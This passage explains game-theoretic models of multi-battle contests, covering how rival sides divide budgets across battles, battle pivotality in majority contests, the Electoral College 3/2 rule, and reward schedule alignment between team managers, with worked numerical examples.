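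The opponent would respond by changing its allocation of 90 and 10. In equilibrium, each side must get the same return from an extra unit of budget in every battle, given the other side's allocation. Robson solves this problem for any number of battles and unequal budgets, allowing each battle its own value z, bias α and discriminatory power r, where r is at most 1.

A's return in a battle is z × r × p(1 − p)/x, and it must be the same in every battle, so A's input x is proportional to z × r × p(1 − p). B's return has the same numerator, with y in place of x, so B's input is proportional to the same quantity. Both sides therefore divide their budgets in the same proportions, and the ratio y/x in every battle equals k, B's budget divided by A's.

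This also makes the equilibrium easy to calculate. When the ratio of inputs is k in every battle, A's chance of winning each one is α/(α + k^r), which depends only on the bias, r and the two budgets. Each battle's weight is the product of its closeness, z and r, and its share of each budget is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

If there is no bias and r is the same in every battle, A's chance of winning is also the same in every battle. Closeness and r then don't affect the split, and both sides divide their budgets in proportion to the battles' values, as Friedman found in 1958 for the lottery rule. This is true even if one side is a hundred times richer, because each side still has to spend its whole budget on the battles, and one-sidedness reduces a battle's share only if other battles are closer.

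For a case with bias, take the match-ups in an example by Kuang and colleagues, in which A's odds under equal spending are 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. Let r be 1, and let the battles have equal values. The table shows what happens with equal budgets and when B has four times A's budget:

| Battle | A's chance, equal budgets | Closeness | Share of each budget | A's chance, B four times richer | Share of each budget |
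|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.395 | 20% | 0.253 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.253 | 50% | 0.395 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.351 | 33% | 0.351 |

With equal budgets, battle 1 is balanced and receives the most. When B is four times richer, its extra spending exactly offsets A's advantage in battle 2. Battle 2 is then balanced and receives the most from both sides, although only the budgets have changed. Robson's general rule is that strengthening A in a battle increases spending there while A is the underdog at the equilibrium inputs, and reduces it once A is the favourite.

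Small departures from these shares only slightly reduce the number of battles a team can expect to win. With equal budgets, A wins 1.967 battles on average in equilibrium, and it would still win 1.953 if it split its budget evenly while B kept to its equilibrium shares. The loss grows when battles differ more. Suppose three battles have equal value, two are balanced, and A has a 99% chance of winning the other. That lopsided battle should receive only 1.9% of each team's budget, so an even split would waste almost a third of the budget on it. It would have to be worth about 25 times as much to attract the same spending as either balanced battle.

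Spending more than the rival in every battle does not guarantee winning more of them. In the table's example, if A has 80 units and B has 100, B spends a quarter more than A in each battle, but A wins 1.82 of the three on average because its players are stronger. Robson proves that such cases exist and finds that a small increase in r in any battle helps the side with the larger budget.

Equal proportions depend on the two sides agreeing about what each battle is worth. Liu and colleagues cite an example by Kim and colleagues in which the sides disagree and there is more than one pure equilibrium. They show that when the sides disagree, one can gain by committing to its division first and letting its opponent see it, and in some cases the opponent gains too. When the sides agree on the values and r is at most 1, neither can gain this way, because the game is constant-sum and has a pure equilibrium.

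### How a balanced battle can receive nothing

With the Tullock form, at least one side spends something on every battle of positive value in equilibrium, because if neither did, either could win the battle with a token amount. Robson shows that head starts change this, because both sides then have a chance of winning without spending anything.

Suppose two battles have equal value, and each side has a budget of 100. Each side already has 150 units in battle 1 and 20 in battle 2, and its chance of winning a battle is its share of all the units there. Both battles are balanced, yet by Robson's condition each side puts its whole budget into battle 2. With the budget included, each side has 270 units and would like 135 in each battle, but it already has more than that in battle 1.

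An extra unit in battle 1 adds to a stock of 150, while even the last unit in battle 2 adds to a stock of just under 120. Closeness is 0.25 in both, but the unit returns less in battle 1 because it is a smaller percentage increase. Neither side would add to battle 1 unless it was worth more than 1.25 times as much as battle 2. High closeness attracts spending only to the extent that new money can still change the ratio of the two sides' strength.

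### When discriminatory power exceeds 1

The solution so far relies on each extra unit in a battle adding less to the chance of winning than the one before. This is always true when r is at most 1. When r is above 1, the first units may add very little and later ones more. Against 10 units at r = 2, for instance, the first unit gives a 1% chance of winning, while the sixth raises the chance from 20% to 26%. A team can then do better by giving up one battle and concentrating on the others.

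Suppose A has 100 units and B has 50 in a contest of three equal, unbiased battles with r = 2. If both divide evenly, B has a 20% chance in each battle and wins 0.6 battles on average. If B instead leaves one battle empty and puts 25 units in each of the others, its chance in those two rises to 36% and it wins 0.72 on average. Neither the even split nor any other pair of fixed divisions is therefore an equilibrium. An extra unit would return the same in all three battles only under an even split, and if B always left the same battle empty, A would withdraw nearly all its units from it. The sides therefore have to randomise, as in Colonel Blotto.

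An r above 1 doesn't always have this effect. If both sides have 100 units in the same example, dividing evenly is still an equilibrium at r = 2, because a side that abandons one battle wins only 1.38 battles on average instead of 1.5. At r = 3 that side wins 1.54, so dividing evenly is no longer an equilibrium.

*Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* (Xu and Zhou, 2018) considers sides that each try to maximize the total value of the battles they win. It shows that a pure equilibrium exists for any budgets and prizes if r is at most 1 in every battle. It also gives examples with no pure equilibrium even though r exceeds 1 in only one battle.

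The limit on r matters less if a side needs something from every battle. Stephenson (2024), in *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields*, gives the example of ride-hailing companies, which compete for both drivers and passengers and have little use for one without the other. In this model, each side receives a share of every prize instead of a chance to win it, and a side with no share of one prize gets a payoff of zero. When prizes complement each other this way, there is exactly one pure equilibrium however large r is, and in it each side divides its budget in proportion to the prizes' values.

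Complementarity works because it removes the reward for concentrating the budget on one battle. Suppose two battles are worth 2/3 and 1/3, budgets are equal, and r is very large. If both sides divide their budgets in proportion to value, a side whose payoff is the sum of the values it wins can expect half the total. If it puts everything into the larger battle, it wins that battle almost for certain and gets 2/3. With complementary prizes, the same move would leave it with nothing because it would lose the smaller battle.

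A side with half its rival's budget and no other disadvantage would receive 20% of every complementary prize at r = 2, but only about 0.1% at r = 10. In the General Lotto game, where values add up, the same side could still win a quarter of the total.

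## Pivotality: the chance that a battle decides the majority

Robson's solution suits sides that want as much total value as possible. When a team instead needs to win a majority of 2N + 1 battles, winning a given battle matters only if each team wins exactly N of the other 2N. Kuang and colleagues call the probability of this even split the battle's pivotality, written θ.

### What a better chance in one battle is worth

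Suppose the outcomes of the battles are independent, and team A wins the battle at hand with probability p. If A wins more than N of the others, it already has a majority. If it wins exactly N, it also needs this one, and if it wins fewer, it has lost. Therefore

A's chance of victory = Pr(A wins at least N + 1 of the others) + θ × p,

d(A's chance of victory)/dp = θ.

The second line follows because neither θ nor the first term depends on p. The same formula holds for B with 1 − p in place of p, and θ stays the same because an even split is even for both teams. If a battle's pivotality is 0.4, raising A's chance of winning it from 50% to 60% raises A's chance of winning the contest by 4 percentage points and lowers B's by the same amount.

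Take the earlier match-ups in which A wins the three battles with probabilities 1/2, 4/5 and 2/3. Battle 1 decides the contest if A wins exactly one of the other two:

θ₁ = 4/5 × 1/3 + 1/5 × 2/3 = 2/5.

Battles 2 and 3 each have a pivotality of 1/2. For each, the other two battles include battle 1, which is balanced, so those two are equally likely to split or go the same way. A wins both battles 2 and 3 with probability 8/15 and exactly one of them with probability 2/5, so its chance of winning the contest is 8/15 + 2/5 × 1/2, or about 73%.

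The formula covers changes in one battle at a time, because changing several chances at once also changes the pivotalities. In the opening comparison, team A could have a 60% chance in each of three battles or chances of 85%, 85% and 5%. At 60% each, every battle has a pivotality of 0.48. Multiplying each change by 0.48 and adding the results gives a loss of 2.4 percentage points for the lopsided plan, but A's chance of winning the majority actually rises by almost 9 points. The pivotality of the first two battles rises to 0.815, while that of the third falls to 0.255.

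### Counting even splits in a longer contest

With 51 battles, the other 50 can split evenly in about 126 trillion ways, too many to list, so Kuang and colleagues use a polynomial to calculate pivotality. Each battle contributes a factor q + px, where p is A's chance of winning it and q is B's. When we multiply the factors, the power of x counts A's victories, so the coefficient of x^m is the probability that A wins exactly m battles. If we leave out one battle's factor, the coefficient of x^N in the product of the rest is that battle's pivotality.

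Suppose a battle has four companions, which A wins with probabilities of 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%. Multiplying the factors in pairs gives

(0.2 + 0.8x)(0.4 + 0.6x) = 0.08 + 0.44x + 0.48x²,

(0.5 + 0.5x)(0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.35 + 0.50x + 0.15x².

The coefficient of x² in the full product is 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.44 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.35, or 0.40.

To find every battle's pivotality, we can multiply all the factors once and then divide out one battle's factor at a time. In the three-battle example, the full product is (1 + 7x + 14x² + 8x³)/30. Dividing by battle 2's factor, 1/5 + 4x/5, leaves 1/6 + x/2 + x²/3, and the coefficient of x is the pivotality of 1/2 found above. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of battles.

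The table gives the pivotality of each battle when A has the same chance in all of them:

| Number of battles | A wins each with 50% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.368 | 0.346 |
| 51 | 0.112 | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

In an evenly matched contest, pivotality falls slowly as the number of battles N grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. If one team has a small advantage in every battle, pivotality changes little in a short contest but falls much further in a long one, because the other battles are much less likely to split evenly. Neither effect changes how a team divides a fixed budget among identical battles, since they all remain equally pivotal.

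### A close battle that rarely matters

A battle's closeness depends on the two teams' chances in that battle, while its pivotality depends only on their chances in the other battles. Suppose a contest has three battles, one of them balanced, and A has a 99% chance of winning each of the other two. The balanced battle decides the majority only if the teams split the other two, which has probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0198. If A instead has a 99% chance of winning one of them and B has a 99% chance of winning the other, the probability of a split is 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.9802. The balanced battle is equally close in both cases, but it is about fifty times as likely to decide the contest in the second.

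Conversely, a battle can be highly pivotal even when spending on it is useless. *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (Klumpp and Polborn, 2005) considers districts that one candidate is sure to win, such as her home state. Suppose there are five districts, one assured to A and the other four balanced. Each of the five then has a pivotality of 3/8, but neither candidate should spend anything in A's assured district, because the result there cannot change.

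### Snyder's parties: more seats or a majority

Pivotality helps explain why the two party goals that Snyder compared in 1989 can lead to different spending. In Snyder's model of legislative elections, as Robson describes it, all seats have the same value, outcomes are independent, and each party can buy as many campaign resources as it likes at a constant cost per unit.

According to Robson, Snyder finds that parties maximising their expected number of seats match each other's effort in each contest. This follows from the earlier formula for the marginal return, because both parties gain the same from winning a seat, pay the same price and face the same closeness, so they stop spending at the same amount. Under Robson's contest rule, that amount can vary between seats. If r is the same everywhere and one party would win a seat 80% of the time at equal spending, each party spends 64% as much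 on that seat as on an even one.

If the parties instead maximise their chance of a majority, each seat's value is the majority's value times the seat's pivotality. With three even seats and a majority worth 80, each seat is worth 40. Under the lottery rule, each party spends a quarter of that value, 10, on each seat, as in the example near the start. With five seats, each party spends 7.5 per seat and 37.5 in total, for a one-half chance of winning 80.

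With seven seats, the same formula gives total spending of 43.75 per party, more than the 40 each can expect to win. Either party would then do better to spend nothing, so this cannot be an equilibrium, and the parties have to randomise. Klumpp and Polborn find that, when enough districts vote simultaneously, the candidates' combined expected spending equals the value of the prize.

The majority goal also changes where the parties spend when one of them is ahead. Compare two seats, s and t, which A wins with probabilities p_s and p_t. Let a be the probability that A wins exactly N of the remaining 2N − 1 seats, and b the probability that it wins exactly N − 1. Counting the even splits gives

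θ_s − θ_t = (p_s − p_t)(a − b).

If A is ahead in the remaining seats, a is normally larger than b, so the seat where A is stronger is more pivotal. When A does badly enough elsewhere to put the majority in doubt, it needs to win the seats where it is strong.

Suppose A would win five seats with probabilities of 80%, 20%, 60%, 60% and 60% if both parties spent the same in each. The 80% and 20% seats are equally close, so parties that wanted as many seats as possible would spend the same on both. But the 80% seat has a pivotality of 0.403, and the 20% seat has 0.317. If r is the same in both seats, parties that want a majority therefore each spend about 27% more on the 80% seat than on the 20% seat, in an equilibrium where neither randomises. The leading party shifts money towards defending its own seats, and its opponent attacks those seats because winning them is its most likely way to a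 majority.

### Battles of unequal weight

In many contests, some battles count for more than others. A battle is then pivotal if a team's wins in the other battles fall short of a majority of the total weight, but winning this one would give it that majority. Battles of different weight can be equally pivotal, as those worth 35, 30 and 25 were in the earlier example.

Battles can also differ more in pivotality than in weight. Duffy and Matros consider one battle with weight 3 and four with weight 1, so a team needs 4 of the 7 points. The large battle decides the contest unless one team wins all four small ones. A small battle decides it only if one team wins the large battle and the other wins the remaining three small ones. If every battle is even, the large battle has a pivotality of 7/8 and each small one has a pivotality of 1/8. With equal budgets and the lottery rule, each team puts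 7/11 of its budget into the large battle and 1/11 into each small one. The large battle therefore receives seven times as much as a small one, although it has only three times the weight.

These shares follow the Banzhaf power index, which counts the winning combinations that would become losing ones without a given member. Duffy and Matros credit the result for equal budgets to a 1979 paper by Lake. The index treats all combinations as equally likely, so it can give the wrong shares when one team is richer. If A has twice B's budget in the same example, A wins each battle two-thirds of the time. According to Duffy and Matros's formula for any pure equilibrium, each small battle's share then rises from 9.1% to 9.6%, and the large battle's falls from 63.6% to 61.5%.

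The best-known rule for battles of unequal weight comes from *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning* (Brams and Davis, 1974), which concluded that the Electoral College leads candidates to divide their resources roughly in proportion to the 3/2 power of each state's electoral votes. A state with nine times as many electoral votes as another would receive 27 times the resources, or three times as much per electoral vote.

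Yet the rule comes from the pivotality of voters within a state, not from a large state's chance of deciding the presidency. As Morales and Thraves (2020) explain in *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns*, Brams and Davis assumed that candidates match each other's spending in every state and maximise their expected number of electoral votes.

Suppose a state has n uncommitted voters, who choose independently and with even odds when the candidates spend the same. A single voter is decisive if the others split evenly, which has a probability proportional to 1/√n. Extra spending slightly raises the chance of winning each of the n voters, so its effect on the state's result is proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n. A state worth v electoral votes therefore receives spending in proportion to v√n. If the number of uncommitted voters is proportional to v, spending is proportional to v^(3/2).

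If each voter responds to spending by the lottery rule, then near equal spending the state as a whole behaves like a battle with discriminatory power of about 0.8√n, where n is the number of uncommitted voters. This is 8 for a hundred voters and 800 for a million. As the previous section showed, when this value is far above 1, a side gains by giving up some battles and concentrating on others. A candidate who abandons a state that takes 1% of her budget can outspend her opponent by 1% everywhere else. In this model, she is almost certain to win any other state with a million uncommitted voters. Brams and Davis acknowledge that their solution is stable only against small deviations.

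They nevertheless found that it explained quite well how presidential and vice-presidential candidates divided their time in the 1960 to 1972 campaigns. An exception was George Wallace's third-party campaign in 1968, for which simple proportionality fitted slightly better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.84. Wallace and his running mate did not campaign in nearly a third of the states, so both correlations are hard to interpret.

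Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, argued that much of this apparent support came from competitiveness. Large states tended to have closer races, so candidates who campaigned where races were close would have favoured large states anyway. After controlling for competitiveness, they still found some bias towards large states in the close elections of 1960 and 1968, which they attributed to candidates skipping some states and to repeated planning during the campaign.

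Colantoni and colleagues analysed the first five weeks and the last three weeks separately. Their estimated exponents were between 0.76 and 1.22, except for Lyndon Johnson's in 1964, which was 0.39. An exponent of 1 would mean that spending was proportional to electoral votes. Only Johnson's differed significantly from 1, although the method relied on an assumption they called tenuous. They concluded that the main cause of the bias was the rule that gives a state's winner all its votes, rather than the states' unequal weights.

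Brams and Davis replied that their model already accounted for competitiveness, since it predicts smaller percentage margins in larger states. In their *Rejoinder to 'Comment' by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis* (1975), Colantoni and colleagues agreed that the model predicts this and that their own data showed the pattern. But they pointed out that the model also predicts the size of the margins.

If a million voters choose independently and with even odds, the typical margin is about 0.1% of the vote. Margins of several percentage points are common even in close elections, so voters within a state must tend to move together. If statewide swings cause most of the uncertainty and are equally large in big and small states, a small gain in vote share is equally likely to tip a big state or a small one. The factor √n then disappears, and spending becomes proportional to electoral votes.

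### When the battles move together

A swing can also affect many battles at once. A recession may cost a party votes in every district, and illness may weaken all of a team's players on the same day. Snyder, Robson, and Kuang and colleagues all assume that outcomes are independent, although Robson notes that it is easy to imagine situations where they are not.

Suppose A is equally likely to have a good day or a bad day. Its chance of winning each of three battles is 80% on a good day and 20% on a bad day. Each battle is balanced overall, so if outcomes were independent, each would have a pivotality of 0.5. But on either kind of day, the other two battles split with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, so pivotality is only 0.32. With 101 battles and chances of 60% and 40%, pivotality is 0.010, compared with 0.080 if outcomes were independent.

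In a lopsided contest, a common shock can raise pivotality instead. If A has an independent 60% chance of winning each of 101 battles, each battle's pivotality is 0.010. If A's chance is instead 50% on half of all days and 70% on the others, its average chance is still 60%, but pivotality rises to 0.040, because the other 100 battles are much more likely to split evenly on the days when A has no advantage.

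Correlation also changes what an even split implies about the battle at hand. The formula for A's chance of victory becomes

Pr(A wins at least N + 1 of the others) + θ × Pr(A wins this battle, given that the others split evenly).

A team therefore needs to know how spending would change its chance of winning a battle when that battle decides the majority. Its average chance of winning the battle can be a poor guide to this.

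As an extreme case, suppose A leads by 10 percentage points in district 1, is level in district 2 and trails by 10 points in district 3. The only uncertainty is a national swing that changes A's lead by the same amount everywhere, with every value between −20 and +20 points equally likely. A wins the three districts with probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%. If the outcomes were independent, the pivotalities would be 0.5, 0.625 and 0.5, so all three districts would seem worth contesting.

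Districts 2 and 3 split only when the swing is between 0 and 10 points in A's favour, and A is then certain to win district 1. A larger lead in district 1 would let A hold the district in some bad years, but A would lose the other two anyway. Extra support in district 3 doesn't help A either, because whenever A comes close to winning it, A already has the other two. One extra point of support in district 2, however, raises A's chance of a majority by 2.5 percentage points. Only the median district matters for A, and the same is true for B.

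*The Race to the Base* (Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir, 2018) finds a similar focus on the middle when parties compete with policies instead of money. In its model, neither party knows how voters' preferences will shift during the campaign, and each cares about its number of seats as well as winning a majority. If one party has only a small initial advantage, both aim their policies at the median voter in the median district. If the advantage is moderate, the stronger party stays in the centre and the weaker one targets its core supporters.

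Real elections combine national swings with local surprises, so districts near the median can matter too. Strömberg's estimates for presidential campaigns therefore use the probability that a state is both close and decisive.

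## Why rival managers divide their budgets in the same proportions

Each battle is equally pivotal for both teams, though the teams may differ in everything else. In equilibrium, each manager gives every battle the same fraction of her budget as her rival does, a result Kuang and colleagues call reward schedule alignment. This differs from what the opening example of rival rewards suggested, which was that A's manager would favour the battles she can win and B's manager would favour others.

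### Two opponents with the same stake

The underlying model comes from *Team Contests with Multiple Pairwise Battles* (Fu, Lu and Pan, 2015). Each team has 2N + 1 players, and each player meets one opponent in one battle. The team that wins a majority of the battles takes the prize, which benefits all its members, including those who lost their own battles. But each player bears the whole cost of her own effort. Fu and colleagues have in mind events such as golf's Ryder Cup and legislative elections, where candidates depend heavily on their own efforts. In the 2010 US Senate races, for example, party money made up only 6% of campaign spending.

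Suppose team A has an 80% chance of winning the contest if its player wins battle 1, and a 30% chance if she loses. Team B's chance is then 20% if its player loses and 70% if he wins. Winning the battle rather than losing it therefore raises either team's chance by 50 percentage points. The two gains are always equal because the teams' chances add up to 100%, and their common size is the battle's pivotality, θ. If every player values the team's victory at 100, both players in battle 1 stand to gain 50 by winning it. Their gains are equal even if one team is much stronger in the other battles, and Fu and colleagues show that they remain equal if some battles count for more than others.

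### From rewards to chances of winning

Kuang and colleagues add an earlier stage in which the managers, with budgets W_A and W_B, publicly promise rewards to their players. In a given battle, manager A promises her player v_A for winning, and manager B promises his player v_B. The players' stakes are then θv_A and θv_B, which differ only because the promises differ.

The players then choose their efforts, e_A and e_B, at costs of c_A and c_B per unit. With the Tullock form, setting the marginal return on effort equal to its cost gives

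e_A = θ × r × p(1 − p) × v_A/c_A.

The expression for B's player is the same, except that it ends with v_B/c_B. Dividing A's expression by B's cancels pivotality, discriminatory power and closeness, which leaves A's odds as given in the earlier section, [(v_A/c_A) / (v_B/c_B)]^r. These odds depend only on the ratio of the two rewards, the ratio of the two costs, and r.

Suppose the reward is 40 for A's player and 20 for B's, effort costs them 2 and 1 per unit respectively, and r is 1. A's player has twice the reward but also twice the cost, so the battle is balanced. If its pivotality is 0.5, each player puts in 2.5 units of effort. If its pivotality is 0.1, each puts in 0.5 units and the battle is still balanced. Lower pivotality makes both players work less without changing their chances of winning.

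This makes the managers' problem much simpler, because a manager can work out the odds in each battle separately and then combine them into her team's chance of winning a majority of the battles.

Fu and colleagues argue that the result holds not only for the Tullock form but for any rule that is homogeneous of degree zero and leads to a single equilibrium in each battle. If both players' stakes and efforts double, their chances of winning stay the same while every gain and cost doubles. Efforts that were best at the original stakes are therefore still best when doubled along with them, so effort is proportional to the stake. This holds even if the greater effort always wins and the players have to randomise. In an example from *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, a player with twice her opponent's ability wins such a battle three-quarters of the time,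 whatever the stake.

The argument assumes that players are risk-neutral and that their costs rise in proportion to effort. It still holds if costs rise with the square of effort, because the cost itself can be treated as the input, with r half as large. With other kinds of rising cost, the odds can depend on the size of the stakes.

### From equal pivotality to equal proportions

As with direct spending, each manager needs the same return from one more unit in every battle. Here that return is θ times the increase in her team's chance of winning the battle. Call it λ_A for A's manager and λ_B for B's. In every battle, then,

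θ × ∂p/∂v_A = λ_A and θ × ∂(1 − p)/∂v_B = λ_B.

Since θ is the same for both teams, dividing A's condition by B's cancels it. The return on A's next unit divided by the return on B's is therefore λ_A/λ_B in every battle.

The second part of the proof uses the fact that only the ratio of rewards matters. If both managers raise their rewards in a battle by 1%, the odds don't change. A 1% increase by A's manager must therefore help her exactly as much as a 1% increase by B's manager would hurt her. In symbols, this is Euler's identity for functions that are homogeneous of degree zero:

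v_A × ∂p/∂v_A = v_B × ∂(1 − p)/∂v_B.

The return on A's next unit divided by the return on B's is therefore also v_B/v_A. Together, the two results give

v_B/v_A = λ_A/λ_B in every battle.

So B's reward is the same multiple of A's in every battle. Since each manager's rewards add up to her budget, that multiple is the budget ratio, k = W_B/W_A.

Suppose A's manager promises rewards of 40 in battle 1 and 30 in battle 2, while B's manager promises 20 and 30. In battle 1, one more unit raises B's reward by 5% but A's by only 2.5%, so it helps B twice as much as A. In battle 2, it helps both equally. If A's manager gets equal returns from a unit in either battle, and so has no reason to move money, B's manager must get twice as much from a unit in battle 1 as from one in battle 2, and she will move money to battle 1. Neither manager will want to move money only if the ratio of A's reward to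 B's is the same in both battles.

These conditions apply only if both managers promise a reward in every battle, so Kuang and colleagues first show that they do. If only B's manager funded a battle, her player would be certain to win it, and she could move some of that reward to another battle without risking this one. If neither manager funded it, either could win it by offering a very small reward.

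If returns are equal across battles, a manager cannot gain from a small change in how the budget is divided, but a large change might still help. For example, a team with chances of 99.9%, 99.9% and 0.1% in three battles wins a majority, and so the contest, 99.8% of the time, as does a team with chances of 0.1%, 99.9% and 99.9%. A team with chances halfway between these, at 50%, 99.9% and 50%, wins only about 75% of the time. Specialising in two battles can therefore beat a compromise that changes the chances in this way.

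But managers choose rewards, and each increase in a reward has less effect than the last. Kuang and colleagues prove that, when r is at most 1 in every battle, the logarithm of a team's chance of victory is a concave function of its rewards. So if no small change to a manager's division of the budget would improve it, that division is the best reply to the rival's. The managers' game has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies, for any odd number of battles and any two budgets. If r is below 1 in every battle, the game has no equilibrium in mixed strategies.

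### What happens to specialisation

In the opening example, with budgets of 100 and 80, even divisions gave A chances of 60%, 60% and 10% in the three battles. In equilibrium, by the formula that the next section explains, both managers put 43.3% of their budgets into each of the first two battles and 13.4% into the third. The table shows what happens if one manager departs from this while the other keeps to it:

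| Change | A's rewards | B's rewards | A's chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3, 43.3, 13.4 | 34.6, 34.6, 10.7 | 40.8% |
| A gives up battle 3 | 50, 50, 0 | 34.6, 34.6, 10.7 | 40.2% |
| A divides evenly | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 34.6, 34.6, 10.7 | 39.5% |
| B leaves only a token in battle 3 | 43.3, 43.3, 13.4 | 39.5, 39.5, 1 | 59.0% |
| B favours battle 1 over battle 2 | 43.3, 43.3, 13.4 | 44.6, 24.6, 10.7 | 41.4% |

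Giving up battle 3 raised A's chance from 41% to 48% when B divided evenly, but here it lowers A's chance slightly. B's manager already spends little on battle 3, so A frees less money than before by withdrawing and gives up a lightly defended battle. B's manager cannot safely abandon the battle either, because A could still gain enough from it to leave B worse off.

A's weakness in battle 3 leads both managers to promise less there, rather than to specialise in different battles. A is very likely to lose this battle, so a 1% increase in reward has only a small effect on the odds, and the effect is the same size whichever team pays for it. Both managers therefore do better to spend their next unit elsewhere. In general, differences in players' costs, bias or discriminatory power change how both managers divide their budgets, but the two still use the same proportions.

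Equal proportions also mean that neither manager gains an advantage from her division. In equilibrium, A wins the contest 40.8% of the time, the same as if both managers divided evenly, because the ratio of rewards in every battle equals the budget ratio in both cases. A good division still protects a team against a rival who also divides well. If A's manager divided evenly while B's manager did not, A's chance of winning would fall by more than a percentage point.

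Rival managers divide their budgets in the same proportions in equilibrium, but this does not mean a manager should copy whatever division a rival chooses. In this example, if the rival divides evenly, A does better by giving up battle 3 than by dividing evenly too.

### Ratios produce alignment, and rewards are not needed

Kuang and colleagues contrast their model with Colonel Blotto games, in which contestants send resources directly into battles. They write that this distinction produces alignment instead of specialisation. Their own algebra points to a different cause. Once the players have responded, A's odds in a battle are

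(c_B/c_A)^r × (v_A/v_B)^r.

These are also the odds in a battle with Robson's bias α if α equals (c_B/c_A)^r and the managers spend v_A and v_B directly on the battle, as troops or money. A manager who wants a majority faces the same problem in both cases, so direct spending must also lead to equal proportions.

Duffy and Matros had already derived this in 2015 for direct spending under the lottery rule, with no players or promises involved. In every battle that can affect the result, the ratio of the two sides' spending equals the ratio of their budgets, which follows from dividing one side's condition for the best allocation by the other's. Friedman's proportional rule of 1958 is another case, for sides that want as much total value as possible. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail, 2020) extends proportional division to any number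 of contestants who meet in a sequence of battles under the lottery rule.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kuang and colleagues give a more convincing explanation. They attribute alignment to homogeneity of degree zero and warn not to expect it under rules that depend on the difference between inputs.

Their main advance is proving that the equilibrium exists. The proof also applies to direct spending, because the two problems are identical. Duffy and Matros could show that an equilibrium exists only in small contests with similar budgets. With four battles, for instance, they required that neither budget exceed 11/9 times the other. The newer proof covers any odd number of equally weighted battles without such limits, as long as r is at most 1.

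Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, find that two sides with unequal budgets both divide them evenly over identical battles under a wide class of rules. The class includes rules that are not homogeneous of degree zero, such as a lottery in which each side has one free unit in every battle. Both sides divide evenly because the battles are alike. Alignment depends on the ratio rule only when battles differ, so a contest over identical battles cannot be used to test whether ratios are responsible.

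The contrast with Blotto games does hold when the larger force always wins. The two sides must then randomise, so their actual divisions usually differ, although in the solutions described earlier both sides still spend the same fraction of their budgets on each battle on average. In this case it does matter whether managers divide troops or rewards. If A sends 51 troops against 49, A wins for certain. But if A's manager promises a player a reward of 51, and an equally able opponent is promised 49, the result is less certain. When the greater effort always wins, both players randomise their efforts, and A's player wins only 52% of the time.

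When a battle's rule strongly favours the side that commits more, the odds are therefore less sensitive to promised rewards than to troops, because players choose how much effort to make in response to the rewards. With three such battles, equal budgets and equally able players, it is an equilibrium for both managers to divide their budgets evenly, whereas an even division of troops is not an equilibrium. The existence proof of Kuang and colleagues does not cover this case, because the odds respond to rewards as if r were between 1 and 2.

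### What the contracts assume

In the model, a player gains nothing from her team's victory except the promised reward. Athletes usually want to win anyway, and a firm may value the reputation that comes with a successful bid. Such motives can make the managers' schedules differ.

Suppose three matches are alike, r is 1, and A's manager has 100 to promise while B's has 60. One of A's players also values a team victory at 20 for its own sake, so A's players have 120 to gain in total. In equilibrium, each of A's players has 40 to gain and each of B's has 20. A's manager therefore promises 20 to the player who already values victory and 40 to each of the others, while B's manager promises 20 to everyone. A's budget shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, and B's are all one-third. The two teams divide their players' total gains from victory in the same proportions, but this division matches that of the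 managers' budgets only if players have no reason to care about the result beyond what they are promised.

Payments after a defeat have a similar effect. The manager would never choose to make them, but a contract may oblige her to. Kuang and colleagues note that their argument does not cover such compulsory payments, or payments that a team needs to attract players or share risk with them. If a player receives 50 after a victory and 10 after a defeat, her incentive is the difference, 40, and the rival managers would divide these differences across the battles in the same proportions.

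Rewards for winning one's own battle are a bigger problem for this result. Suppose two equally able players would receive 60 and 30 if their teams won. With r = 1, A's player wins two-thirds of the time, whatever the battle's pivotality. Now add a prize of 30 for whoever wins the battle. At a pivotality of 0.5, the stakes are 60 and 45, and A's player wins 57% of the time. At a pivotality of 0.1, the stakes are 36 and 33, and she wins 52% of the time. Pivotality no longer cancels, so a reward in one battle can change the odds in all the others. Fu and colleagues identify this problem for players who value the team's prize differently. The problem is common in legislative elections, where a winning candidate keeps her seat whichever party controls the chamber.

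A manager might also pay a player only if the player and the team both win. This gives a stronger incentive, but one that is no longer equally strong on the two sides. Suppose a contest has three battles, and A has an 80% chance of winning each of the other two. If A's player wins her battle, she is paid unless her team loses both of the others, so her chance of being paid is 96%. If B's player wins his, his chance is only 36%. Under a reward for team victory alone, each player's incentive would be the reward multiplied by the same pivotality, 0.32. The proof of alignment depends on that common factor, and Kuang and colleagues leave contracts tied to individual results for future work.

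The assumption that managers cannot keep any of the money matters less for the proportions. A manager who could keep what she did not promise would also choose how much to promise in total. But the team pays all the rewards if it wins and none otherwise, so a unit promised to one player costs her as much as a unit promised to another, and she would still want equal returns in every battle. In any equilibrium where both managers fund every battle, they would therefore still divide their chosen totals in the same proportions.

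Kuang and colleagues regard procurement as the real case closest to the model. In a defence competition, two lead contractors each assemble a group of firms, with different firms responsible for propulsion, avionics or software. The shares of work that a lead contractor promises are worth nothing if the bid fails, which matches the model's assumption. The majority rule fits less well because buyers often use weighted scores, minimum technical standards and overall judgement, and a large lead in one subsystem may make up for narrow defeats in two others.

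In team sports, the title can depend strictly on winning a majority of matches, and a federation can announce a fixed bonus pool that it pays only if its team wins the title. The model also requires that each player appear in only one match and that the pairings already be settled. If observers know how each federation has divided its pool, they can test the model directly, because both federations should have assigned the same percentage to each match. A mismatch would count against the theory only if the players cared little about the title itself, or if someone could measure how much each player cared.

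## How large a share each battle receives

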